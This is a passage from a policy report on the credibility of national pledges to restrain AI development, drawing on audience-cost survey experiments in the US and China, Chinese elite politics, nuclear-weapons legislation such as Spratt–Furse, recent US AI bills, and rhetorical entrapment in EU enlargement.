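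If Americans are more lenient towards an ally than towards a rival, they may be even more lenient towards their own government, though the experiment did not test this. The rival's citizens would then be the most likely to resent a broken pledge, but they cannot vote in the country that broke it.

### When keeping the promise costs more

A leader who has promised restraint must either keep the promise or break it, so the relevant comparison is between two presidents who made the same promise. In the 2014 experiment, approval was 51% for the one who stayed out and 41% for the one who went in, which gives a president a 10-point incentive to keep the promise. But the scenario involved no threat to the United States. Suppose a rival has made a matching pledge, and voters withdraw some support from a president who holds back while the rival moves ahead. The table combines the experiment's figures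 for breaking a promise with two invented values for this loss of support, 5 and 15 points.

| | Keeps the pledge | Breaks it without a reason | Breaks it, citing the rival's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | **51%** | 41% | No such reason available |
| Rival moves ahead, voters mildly worried | 46% | 41% | **51%** |
| Rival moves ahead, voters alarmed | 36% | 41% | **51%** |

A president with no excuse keeps the pledge until holding back would lose them more than 10 points, while one who can cite the rival's conduct breaks it as soon as holding back would lose them any. The national interest may also favor breaking the pledge, as it does in the version of the training pledge where a lead is valuable.

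This need not worry a rival that is keeping its own word, because the pledge then works like one that lapses only if the other side cheats. Something like this happened with nuclear tests. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The American military and weapons laboratories wanted to resume, but President Kennedy held off until the Soviet Union began testing again in September 1961. American underground tests followed two weeks later. The Soviet tests gave Kennedy an excuse that voters could easily see. The Soviet Union also had excuses, citing French tests and the tension over Berlin.

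However, voters react to what they believe the rival is doing, and politicians can influence that belief. In the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy accused Dwight Eisenhower's administration of letting the Soviet Union open a "missile gap", but the gap turned out to be in America's favor. A president keeping an AI pledge could face a similar charge from an opponent or from companies that wanted to train larger models. A president who wanted to abandon the pledge could also claim that the rival was getting ahead, and so move from the top row of the table to one of the others even though the rival had done nothing.

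Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found in "Hawks, Doves, and Peace" (2019), another survey experiment on Americans, that a hawkish president has an advantage over a dovish one in seeking better relations with a rival. Voters seem to reason that if even a hawk favors conciliation, it is probably wise. A hawk should therefore lose less support than a dove would by keeping a pledge of restraint. But voters might extend the same trust to a hawk who said the time for restraint was over, so a hawk's pledge isn't necessarily more binding.

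### What polls about AI can show

Americans seem ready to support restraint in AI. Eight in ten adults think the government should prioritize keeping the technology under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, with concern in both parties. Concern was already widespread in February, when 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

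Polls on the pace of AI measure what people want, not how much a broken promise would add to their disapproval. Suppose two presidents both allow a training run that most voters think reckless, and only one of them had pledged not to. If 60% disapprove of the president who made no pledge and 65% of the one who did, the audience cost is 5 points, however strongly the public feels about AI. An experiment on AI pledges would have to compare two such presidents.

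A pledge may even add less when the public has firm views. If Chaudoin is right, people who already think AI is moving too fast would condemn the training run anyway, and those who want to go faster would forgive it. The reaction to the broken promise would come mostly from undecided people, and 16% of Pew Research Center's respondents said they were not sure. If only that 16% reacted, and by as much as the undecided did over the metal brackets, the president's overall approval would fall by about 2 points.

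Polls favoring caution should reassure a rival only if voters would still want caution after news that the rival was ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll asked about AI development in general, so it doesn't show whether voters would still prefer caution after learning that China had broken a promise.

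The October poll suggests how support might erode. Slightly under half of adults called competing with China highly important, and 64% think AI is developing too fast. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must hold both views. They could support a pledge when a president makes it and also support dropping it when China appears to pull ahead, without feeling that they had changed their minds.

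Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown, is handling AI. Some of them surely have other complaints, such as the threat to jobs. But a president who accepts that much disapproval on the issue is unlikely to keep a promise about AI just to avoid a few more points of disapproval.

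## Audience costs in authoritarian states and the commitments of Chinese leaders

The surveys in the last chapter were mostly of Americans, who can vote a president out of office. China's leader, Xi Jinping, does not face voters, and scholars once generally assumed that leaders like him could not create audience costs. But the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in "Autocratic Audience Costs" (2008) that most autocrats do answer to an audience, made up of the officials and officers who could remove them.

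### Officials as an audience

Weeks set three conditions for an audience cost, and none of them requires elections. The audience must be able to punish the leader. It must think worse of a leader who makes a threat and retreats than of one who never made the threat. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the audience could punish the leader.

Officials may find the first condition hard to meet, because plotting against a leader is a stag hunt. Suppose an official gains 3 if a plot succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, because the leader controls the secret police. He should join only if he is more than 75% sure that the plot will succeed. If a failed plotter would lose only 1, perhaps by being demoted, he needs to be only more than 25% sure. But if the official owes his career to the leader and would fall with him, he has nothing to gain from joining.

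The Soviet officials who removed Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, the secret police, which did not answer to him alone. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Stalin and Saddam Hussein personally controlled their secret police and could remove anyone they distrusted. Political scientists call regimes like theirs *personalist*, and Weeks expected their threats to be less credible.

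She tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often the target responded with military action, since targets that took a threat seriously should have done so less often. Her estimates control for the two sides' relative power, the distance between them and the issue at stake.

| Government that began the dispute | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
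| Single-party state | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Weeks also saw no reason why officials would care less than voters about a leader's competence or the country's credibility. Her results fit that view but don't prove it. Downes and Sechser later pointed out that the data include disputes in which nobody made an explicit threat. Targets may also resist personalist leaders because they think such leaders are less willing to accept the losses of a war, an explanation that doesn't involve audience costs.

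### China under Xi

In Weeks's data, China is a single-party state. Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen, whose surveys appear below, also treat it as one. But Susan Shirk argued in "The Return to Personalistic Rule" (2018) that Xi was undoing the system of fixed terms and collective leadership that Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues had built to prevent another Mao. That year China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Weeks thought outsiders could recognize a personalist leader partly by such purges.

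Alice Miller, a longtime analyst of Chinese elite politics, found by contrast that the Politburo appointed in 2017, at the end of Xi's first term, mostly followed established norms. It did break with precedent by including no obvious successor. The party's Central Committee also still has the formal power to choose the leader, which its Soviet counterpart used in 1964 to replace Khrushchev.

The third condition is a problem for China whichever of them is right. Western newspapers reported on Khrushchev's rivals before his fall, so a foreign government could see that he was vulnerable. Rumors about discontent with Xi circulate too, but few outsiders can tell which are true. Even if senior officials could remove Xi, that power would add little to the credibility of his promises unless other governments knew about it.

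### Protests as a signal

Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that an authoritarian government can also show that it is vulnerable by letting people protest against a foreign country. A crowd denouncing the United States may turn on its own government, and the police may face serious consequences for dispersing it. Allowing protests therefore makes it riskier for the government to give way, while preventing them leaves it room to compromise.

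Weiss compares two crises. On 8 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Tens of thousands of students marched in Chinese cities that afternoon, and protesters set fire to the American consul general's residence in Chengdu. Beijing approved some of the marches, and party-led student associations tried to take over the others. In April 2001 an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the fighter's pilot. This time universities kept students off the streets, and police led away the few people who tried to unfurl banners outside the American embassy.

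In an earlier study of the same crises, Weiss concluded that Beijing had expected Bill Clinton to back down in 1999 but George W. Bush to stand firm in 2001. She also concluded that the 1999 protests had been a poor signal. The tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square protests was a few weeks away, and the government was so visibly managing the marches that American officials doubted they threatened it. The United States refused to make concessions over Kosovo or China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The comparison is suggestive, but the crises also differed in that the United States was plainly at fault for the bombing, while each side blamed the other for the collision.

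Weiss's *Powerful Patriots* treats the suppression of protests as a credible signal of reassurance. After an international tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea in July 2016, police reportedly stood outside the Philippine embassy in Beijing and no protests took place (Weiss 2016, *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*). Suppressing protests is credible in a crisis because a government that means to stand firm wants to look firm, and so has little reason to keep the crowds away. But a government that is secretly racing to build AI wants to look restrained, so it would be happy to silence anyone who demanded a faster race. Its rival would therefore learn nothing from the absence of such demands.

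### What Chinese citizens punish

Surveys can show whether the Chinese public objects when its leaders go back on their word. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen, 2021) reports experiments on 5,375 Chinese adults. According to the study's 2018 preprint, 3,261 of them read a version of Tomz's scenario in 2014, with China in place of the United States. In it, the government either stayed out of a war between two other countries or got involved and then backed down. The table shows how many percentage points higher disapproval was when it backed down than when it stayed out.

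| What the government did before backing down | China | United States (Tomz) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force, without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force, with casualties | 13 | 32 |

Chinese respondents punished an empty threat almost as much as Americans did. But Americans became much more critical the further the president had gone before retreating, while Chinese respondents did not. Li and Chen suspect that the Chinese public gives its government credit for showing some strength.

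Backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among party members, compared with 11 points among non-members. Li and Chen see this as some evidence against the idea that regime insiders hold leaders to account. But the gap could easily be due to chance, since only 161 party members read that the government had stayed out. Ordinary members are also not among the few hundred people who choose the leader.

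The most useful result for this report comes from a May 2015 survey about a commitment to cooperate. The 2,114 respondents read that China either stayed out of a United Nations peacekeeping mission or promised to send troops. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China never sent the promised troops than when it made no promise, and 10 points higher when it sent them but withdrew midway. Keeping the promise did not raise disapproval. Of those who disapproved of the broken promise and explained why, 62% mentioned China's reputation or credibility. So Chinese citizens do seem to care whether their government keeps its word in a case where no territory is at stake.

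*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments, one using a hypothetical dispute and the other reminding people of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of *bluster*, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. If promises work the same way, the vague wording of the Lima statement also protects Xi from public disapproval.

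Weiss and Dafoe also found that the government could win approval for holding back by saying that restraint now would bring success later. This argument may be popular in China, but it is awkward for a leader who wants to reassure Washington, which fears that China would hold back now in order to win later.

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, looked at how leaders could make concessions easier to accept. Their 2015 survey in China described a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval of a leader who made concessions rose above the baseline if he did one of the following:

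- pledged economic sanctions instead of force
- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation
- pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

Approval fell below the baseline if the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

These findings suggest that a Chinese leader could keep a promise of restraint more easily, because he could present restraint as peaceful or as good for the economy. They also suggest that Washington should not try to enforce a pledge with military threats, since a leader who then kept it would look as if he had given in. But if leaders can so easily justify backing down from a threat, they may also be able to justify breaking a promise.

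### When a leader quietly breaks a promise

Most of these experiments are about threats, often over territory, where nationalists join in criticizing a leader who backs down. Many nationalists would welcome a broken promise to limit AI. Weiss's analysis of five surveys found that Chinese attitudes to foreign policy are more hawkish than dovish, and that younger people may be more hawkish than their elders. Even the peacekeeping experiment differs from an AI pledge, because breaking the peacekeeping promise meant China did less abroad, whereas breaking a promise to limit AI would let it do more.

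The survey also told respondents about the broken promise. The two broken peacekeeping promises raised disapproval by an average of 8.7 points. If a breach of an AI pledge had the same effect among people who heard about it, but only one person in ten did, disapproval in the whole population would rise by less than 1 point. If the government never published the promise in Chinese, even those who heard about the new system would have no reason to call it a breach.

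People who did find out might complain without being able to act together. Asked what they would do if they disliked a foreign policy, 40% of those surveyed in 2015 said they would do nothing, 17% would complain on social media and 2% would protest. Li and Chen cite a 2013 study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts that found Chinese censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. Li and Chen think online anger still worries the government because it could grow into protest. That is more plausible for anger about an insult by Japan than for anger about a data center that used more chips than it should have.

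A foreign government could publicize the breach, but the accusation might do little harm inside China. State media could call it slander, and Quek and Johnston's result on American threats suggests that pressure from Washington can make concessions less popular.

Weeks argued that her mechanism doesn't require a free press because a leader can't easily hide a retreat from insiders. Insiders would probably know about a secret AI program as well, since some of them would have to run it or pay for it. But officials who had approved the program would be reluctant to punish Xi for it. China's reputation would suffer only if other countries found out, so the officials would be punishing him for getting caught. If the penalty were 10 and the chance of exposure were 20%, the expected penalty would be 2, and cheating would be worthwhile for any gain larger than that.

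### Who could hold Xi to his words on AI

Xi has called for AI to remain under human control several times, including at Lima and at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Of these statements, the one at Lima has the strongest audience inside the party. The Chinese Communist Party has insisted since Mao's time that it must command the army, and its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the nuclear weapons. A machine that could launch them without the commission's order would take power away from the party's leaders, who would have good reason to punish anyone who built one even if Xi had made no promise at Lima.

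The party's leaders have less reason to object to a broken training limit. They would not see a larger model as the same kind of threat to their authority unless they thought they might lose control of it, and some might expect it to strengthen their hold on the country. Military officers might want it for their own purposes. Engineers and company managers would be the first to know about an illicit training run, but they depend on the government for licenses and contracts. They could not punish Xi, though they could leak the news abroad at great personal risk.

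The remaining audience is other governments. China wants developing countries to follow its lead on AI, and a proven lie would make its new organization less attractive to them. International audiences may also be harder to placate than domestic ones. "Managing the Costs of Backing Down" (Quek, Kohama and Tago 2024) reports experiments in Japan based on a real dispute with China. Strategies that reduced the damage to a leader's standing at home generally did nothing for his reputation in the other country. Still, governments that rely on Chinese technology may not protest a breach, just as governments that need American chips might not protest an American one.

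Foreign governments are also unsure how to read signals from inside China. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that observers could take a wave of nationalist outrage there as a sign that the leadership is serious, a bluff or evidence of a struggle within the party. China's growing power also makes its assurances harder to believe. In Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), survey respondents found a Chinese assurance less credible when China was more powerful, and more credible when it had a good reputation.

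Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a 2025 commentary, argues that Beijing's repeated statements about peaceful intentions are evidence analysts should not discard, and it calls some Western commentators' dismissal of them all as propaganda logically brittle. Repeating a promise makes it more credible if the government repeats it to people at home who would notice a change. A rival should therefore check what Chinese officials have read in Chinese. The Foreign Ministry published the Lima sentence, so Xi would contradict his own government's text if he dropped it. But officials who rely on Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting don't know of the agreement on military operations that Bessent described, so they can't hold Xi to it.

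A promise would be more convincing if the Politburo adopted it collectively and party newspapers explained it to officers and officials, because dropping it would embarrass others besides Xi. It would help even more if the party dismissed an official for breaking it and gave that as the reason. Xi has dismissed many senior officers, but the announcements usually cite corruption or violations of discipline, and outsiders rarely learn more.

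## Writing restraint into domestic law

If a promise rests only on Xi's or Trump's word, he can drop it by giving officials new instructions. A government can make this harder by writing the promise into law, since undoing a law usually takes other people's consent. Repealing a statute also takes time, and legislatures mostly vote in public, so a rival gets some warning. Until the law is repealed, government lawyers can refuse to approve forbidden projects, budget officials can refuse to fund them, and prosecutors can charge people who go ahead anyway.

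### What warning is worth

Advance warning can make a promise binding even if nobody would punish the government for breaking it. In the version of the training pledge where a lead is valuable, a country gets 8 if it trains alone, 7 if both countries hold back and 6 if both train. Suppose the rival needs a year to start training. A president who drops the pledge without notice gives his country a year of training alone, worth 8. If repeal takes nine months and the rival starts preparing on the first day, the country trains alone for only three months. Its payoff for the year after repeal is then 6.5 (a quarter of the year at 8 and the rest at 6), less than the 7 it gets by keeping the law. The break-even point is six months' warning. This assumes that the government obeys the law until repeal and does not cheat in secret.

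How much warning a rival gets depends on the legal form of the promise. The table gives the American rules.

| Form | What it takes to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A decision by the president | The Lima statement |
| Executive order or directive | A new order from the president or department head | Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025 |
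| Statute | Majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it | Congress lifted a ban on research into small nuclear weapons in 2003, almost nine months after the Pentagon asked it to |
| Constitutional rule | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states | The states ended Prohibition in 1933, 288 days after Congress proposed repeal |

Biden's order had required companies to report the largest training runs to the government, so a rule close to the subject of the training pledge disappeared in a day. The last two rows took about the same time, but removing a constitutional rule requires far more people to agree. Opponents of repealing a statute can usually insist on 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Still, a frightened Congress can move very fast. It voted to authorize military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and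 at that speed the rival in the example would get almost no warning.

Governments can also change what a rule means without repealing it. Japan has never amended the article of its 1947 constitution that renounces war, but in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted it to let Japanese forces help defend an ally. Courts are often unwilling to intervene in military matters. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives an American president 60 days to fight without Congress's approval. Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and when members of Congress sued, the federal courts dismissed the case because the members lacked standing.

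### A ban on small nuclear weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force reportedly asked the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to study a very small nuclear warhead that could destroy underground bunkers. Members of the House Armed Services Committee feared that such weapons would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. They also thought the work would undercut American efforts to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty and negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives* traces how Congress responded.

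A provision by Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse in the defense authorization act of November 1993 barred the energy secretary, whose department designs America's nuclear weapons, from "research and development which could lead to the production" of a new weapon of less than five kilotons. That limit is a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The department could still design test devices, modify existing weapons to make them safer or more reliable, and study small weapons to counter their spread to other countries.

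The words "could lead to" made the ban broader than it may have needed to be. In 1999 the department's top lawyer concluded that the legality of any work on small weapons was "highly fact dependent". Congress then had to pass another provision clarifying that the department could help the Pentagon study buried targets. The Bush administration said the ban had a "chilling effect" on scientists, who kept well away from anything that might count as a violation. It had a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted the ban repealed. But the law evidently constrained the laboratories for years without any court having to enforce it.

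The campaign for repeal was easy to follow from abroad. In 2002 the House voted to allow research and keep the ban on development, but the change did not survive negotiations with the Senate. The Pentagon asked for full repeal on 4 March 2003, as Kucia reported in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*. Democrats replied that the request would damage American credibility on arms control, according to Government Executive's *White House seeks repeal of ban on low-level nuke research* (2003). In May the Senate voted 51 to 43 to set aside an amendment that would have saved the ban. Two days after the House's final vote, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published *US lifts ban on low-yield N-bombs* (2003). President George W. Bush signed the repeal on 24 November, almost nine months after the Pentagon's request.

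The energy secretary still needed specific approval from Congress to begin engineering development, the stage at which a design becomes a weapon that a factory can build. Senator Jack Reed had proposed keeping a ban at that stage. He and the Republican John Warner agreed that Reed's version would require an administration to get a prohibition lifted, while Warner's would require it to get an authorization. The United States did not deploy a new low-yield warhead until the end of 2019. A rival that started watching in 2003 therefore had about 16 years' notice, mostly because the 1993 ban had stopped work at such an early stage.

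The ban worked well as a source of warning but less well as a way to persuade other states. Its opponents pointed out that no other country had adopted one, and that India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 while it was in force. There is little evidence that it reassured Moscow or Beijing. Repealing it also took less support than the final votes suggest. The House passed the repeal by 362 to 40 and the Senate by 95 to 3, but they were voting on the whole defense budget bill, which few members would have rejected over one section. Congress passes such a bill every year, so a restraint enacted in one can be repealed in the next.

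### American laws and bills on AI

Congress has also used the annual defense bill to address AI and nuclear weapons. The act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after the Lima meeting, made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy carries no penalty. It covers how the decision is carried out and does not expressly forbid letting a machine make it.

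A stronger bill had already failed. In 2023 Senators Ed Markey, Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. It would have prohibited using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control". The ban also covered choosing targets, according to AGORA (2023), a database of AI laws and bills, which lists the measure as defunct. The Pentagon's policy already required a human in the loop, but Markey's press release, reprinted by Framingham Source, described the bill as protection against "any future change in policy".

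The Senate Armed Services Committee took up the idea again in June 2026 in its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

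The draft would also turn much of a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer rewrite those parts alone. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them clearly, while the draft specifies that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The draft includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly on keeping humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would test them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Congress had not finished the bill by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use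 of AI* called for strong limits in the final version.

Both nuclear measures restrict the use of a system. The Pentagon could legally design and install software capable of ordering a launch, and would break the law only if it let the software decide whether to launch. Once it did, a court would be no help. Repeal would give almost no warning, because the system would be ready to switch on. A law modeled on Spratt–Furse would forbid developing the system.

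The most ambitious bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban two kinds of system, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*:

- AI that equals or surpasses human thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so
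- AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity"

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons.

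A rival would have several reasons to doubt this promise. Read literally, the definition might cover models that companies already sell, so it is hard to believe that anyone would enforce it as written. The summary applies the ban to any "person or entity", but American courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government itself, so a rival would want the law to name the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A rival would also have little warning if the law were repealed, because a company that already had the chips could start a forbidden training run that day and finish within months, whereas a new warhead takes years.

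Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill long odds in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. If it became law, that would be informative, because a president who wanted to race could have vetoed it, and Congress could have overridden him only with two-thirds of each house. Its failure would be less informative, since a legislator might oppose it out of dislike for the new department or the definition.

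### Do states avoid tying their hands?

The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues in the introduction to *Untied Hands* that states rarely tie their hands when they make commitments to go to war. A leader who cannot back out of a commitment may have to fight what Reiter calls the wrong war, and in the nuclear age that could destroy the country. Leaders therefore keep a way out, even if this makes their threats less believable. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He also maintains that no state, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has tried to make its threats credible by letting a computer start a war. He thinks states that want to be believed are more likely to sink costs than to tie their hands.

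Reiter does not claim that the same holds for constitutions or criminal law, where he expects people to weigh credibility against flexibility case by case. Promises of AI restraint need the same weighing. A law that keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches preserves a leader's freedom to stay out of a war. On Reiter's reasoning, governments should accept such a law readily, so a rival learns little when they do. A limit on AI training, by contrast, might force a government to let a rival pull ahead, and if leaders fear that as much as losing a war, they will want loopholes.

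The repeal of Spratt–Furse suggests that they will. The administration worked for months to regain a freedom it had no immediate plan to use. Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons program, said shortly after the repeal that there was "no list of low-yield weapons we're thirsting to develop". One of his deputies had told Congress that the next year's program did not need the repeal.

However, it had not given up that freedom voluntarily. Congress had tied the hands of the weapons laboratories, whose work the executive branch oversees. Reiter's argument explains why a leader would not seek such a law, but a legislature that distrusts the leader may pass one anyway. The sponsors of the AI bills belong to the opposition, as this would predict.

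Laws of restraint last longer when the people they protect have a say in repealing them. After the revolution of 1688, the English crown could no longer raise or redirect money without Parliament, where many of its creditors sat or had friends. This made its promises to repay loans more believable. Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989) that the crown's debt rose from about £1 million to £17 million in nine years, and that over the following decades it borrowed at much lower interest rates. China has no votes in Congress, so an American law that protects China survives only as long as enough Americans want it for their own reasons.

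### When only one side obeys

China has no published statute like the American provisions on AI and nuclear weapons. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public and exempt research that stays in the laboratory. Its oldest restraint pledge, the 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first, rests on government statements. The Central Military Commission can issue its own regulations and keep them secret, so it could adopt or cancel a rule about AI in nuclear command without anyone abroad knowing. Chinese law also bars the courts from hearing suits over acts of state in defense and foreign affairs.

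China can amend even its constitution with little warning. The Communist Party published its proposal to remove the limit on presidential terms on 25 February 2018, and the legislature approved it two weeks later by 2,958 votes to 2. Beijing could therefore learn much more from an American statute restraining AI than Washington could from a Chinese one.

This strengthens an objection from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets. *AI Dialogue with China*, which it published in May 2026, welcomes talks but warns that formal limits restrain only the party that honors them. It cites Japan, which left the 1922 system of naval limits after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around it, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Both examples are treaties, but R Street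 applies the argument to unilateral limits too. It argues that if the United States restricts its own AI companies, other countries can catch up or overtake it.

The payoffs of the training pledge support R Street's argument if the American limit is unconditional. China would then get 8 by training and 7 by holding back, so it would gain by training, and the United States would be left with 5. But if the American limit ends as soon as China exceeds it, and American companies can respond quickly, China gets 6 by training and 7 by holding back, so it has a reason not to train.

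Congress wrote such a law in 1992, when it prohibited American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state conducted one after that date. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which ended the legal ban, although Clinton did not resume testing. The condition was too loose for its purpose, because tests by two countries that were not America's main nuclear rivals were enough to release the United States from the limit.

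The naval treaties show that a condition may not restore lost time. When Japan refused to join a new agreement in 1936, Britain, France and the United States included a clause allowing bigger guns if Japan stayed out. The Americans used it to fit 16-inch guns to their next battleships. Britain was building sooner and had already ordered 14-inch guns, which it kept. An AI company that had canceled its chip orders would be in Britain's position.

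A limit that ends if a rival cheats also needs someone to decide whether the rival has cheated. In 2002 Representative Curt Weldon proposed ending the Spratt–Furse ban if the president certified that another country had tested a new nuclear weapon. But the president could also have ended it by certifying that repeal was "in the national security interest", which would have made the statute as easy to undo as a presidential order. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can overrule such a certification only by passing a law, which the president may veto. It could instead provide that the limit stays in force until Congress approves the president's finding. That would reassure a rival that was keeping its word, but would leave the United States bound for longer if the rival had cheated.

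An expiry date is simpler because nobody has to prove anything. It also suits AI, where a limit on computing power can be out of date within a year or two. But opponents can end an expiring law just by blocking a renewal vote, and a rival that knows the expiry date has a reason to prepare for a race when it arrives.

The current bills do not make restraint depend on what rival countries do. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end once an American department had written its rules. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The superintelligence bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from developing superintelligence, but its ban would apply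 at home whether or not these worked. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

A conditional bill might win some of them over. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither man gives up anything by saying this while no such bill exists.

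## How states are held to their own words by argument

A government can make a statement without giving anything up and still find it awkward when somebody quotes it back years later. In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig called one result of this *rhetorical entrapment*. A government that has long justified itself by a standard has no respectable way to reject that standard once it becomes inconvenient. It may still dislike what the standard requires, but it stops objecting and goes along.

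Audience costs depend on citizens who punish a leader for inconsistency, and a loss of reputation means that other states stop believing the government's promises. Entrapment acts earlier, during the argument, because the government can't find a reason for refusing that it is willing to give in public. Entrapment overlaps with reputation, since the government must care about its standing with the people listening. But an audience cost holds leaders only to what they said, whereas entrapment led the governments Schimmelfennig studied to accept something they had never promised.

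### The eastern enlargement of the European Union

After communist rule collapsed in 1989, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and their neighbors asked to join the European Community, which later became the European Union. Only three of its twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted to commit early and firmly to admitting them. The newcomers' farms and poor regions would qualify for the programs that took up about 80% of the Community's budget. Economists expected that admitting them under the existing rules would increase the budget by between a fifth and two-thirds. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France feared that influence would shift towards Germany.

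The applicants had little to bargain with. The Community accounted for 40% to 65% of most of these countries' trade, while they accounted for at most about 5% of its members' trade. The first agreements, concluded in December 1991, offered association but did not promise membership. They also kept protection for farm goods, textiles and steel, the very goods the applicants could sell.

The applicants and their supporters then appealed to the Community's own words. Its founding treaty allowed "any European state" to apply. In December 1989 its leaders had declared that they wanted to overcome Europe's divisions. François Mitterrand, who became the most prominent sceptic of enlargement, had said in 1980 that the existing Community was a "second-best option" that could not represent all of Europe. Hungary's foreign minister pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political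 reasons, despite the economic problems. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, mocked governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then opposed trade concessions on Monday.

The reluctant governments could have answered in three ways. They could have rejected the ideal of a united, democratic Europe, but that would have undercut the basis of their own membership. They could have questioned their critics' motives, which was effective against Margaret Thatcher, who was suspected of wanting a larger Community in order to weaken it, but not against the Czech president, Václav Havel. They could also have said that the applicants weren't ready, which was true in 1991 but was no reason to refuse them membership later.

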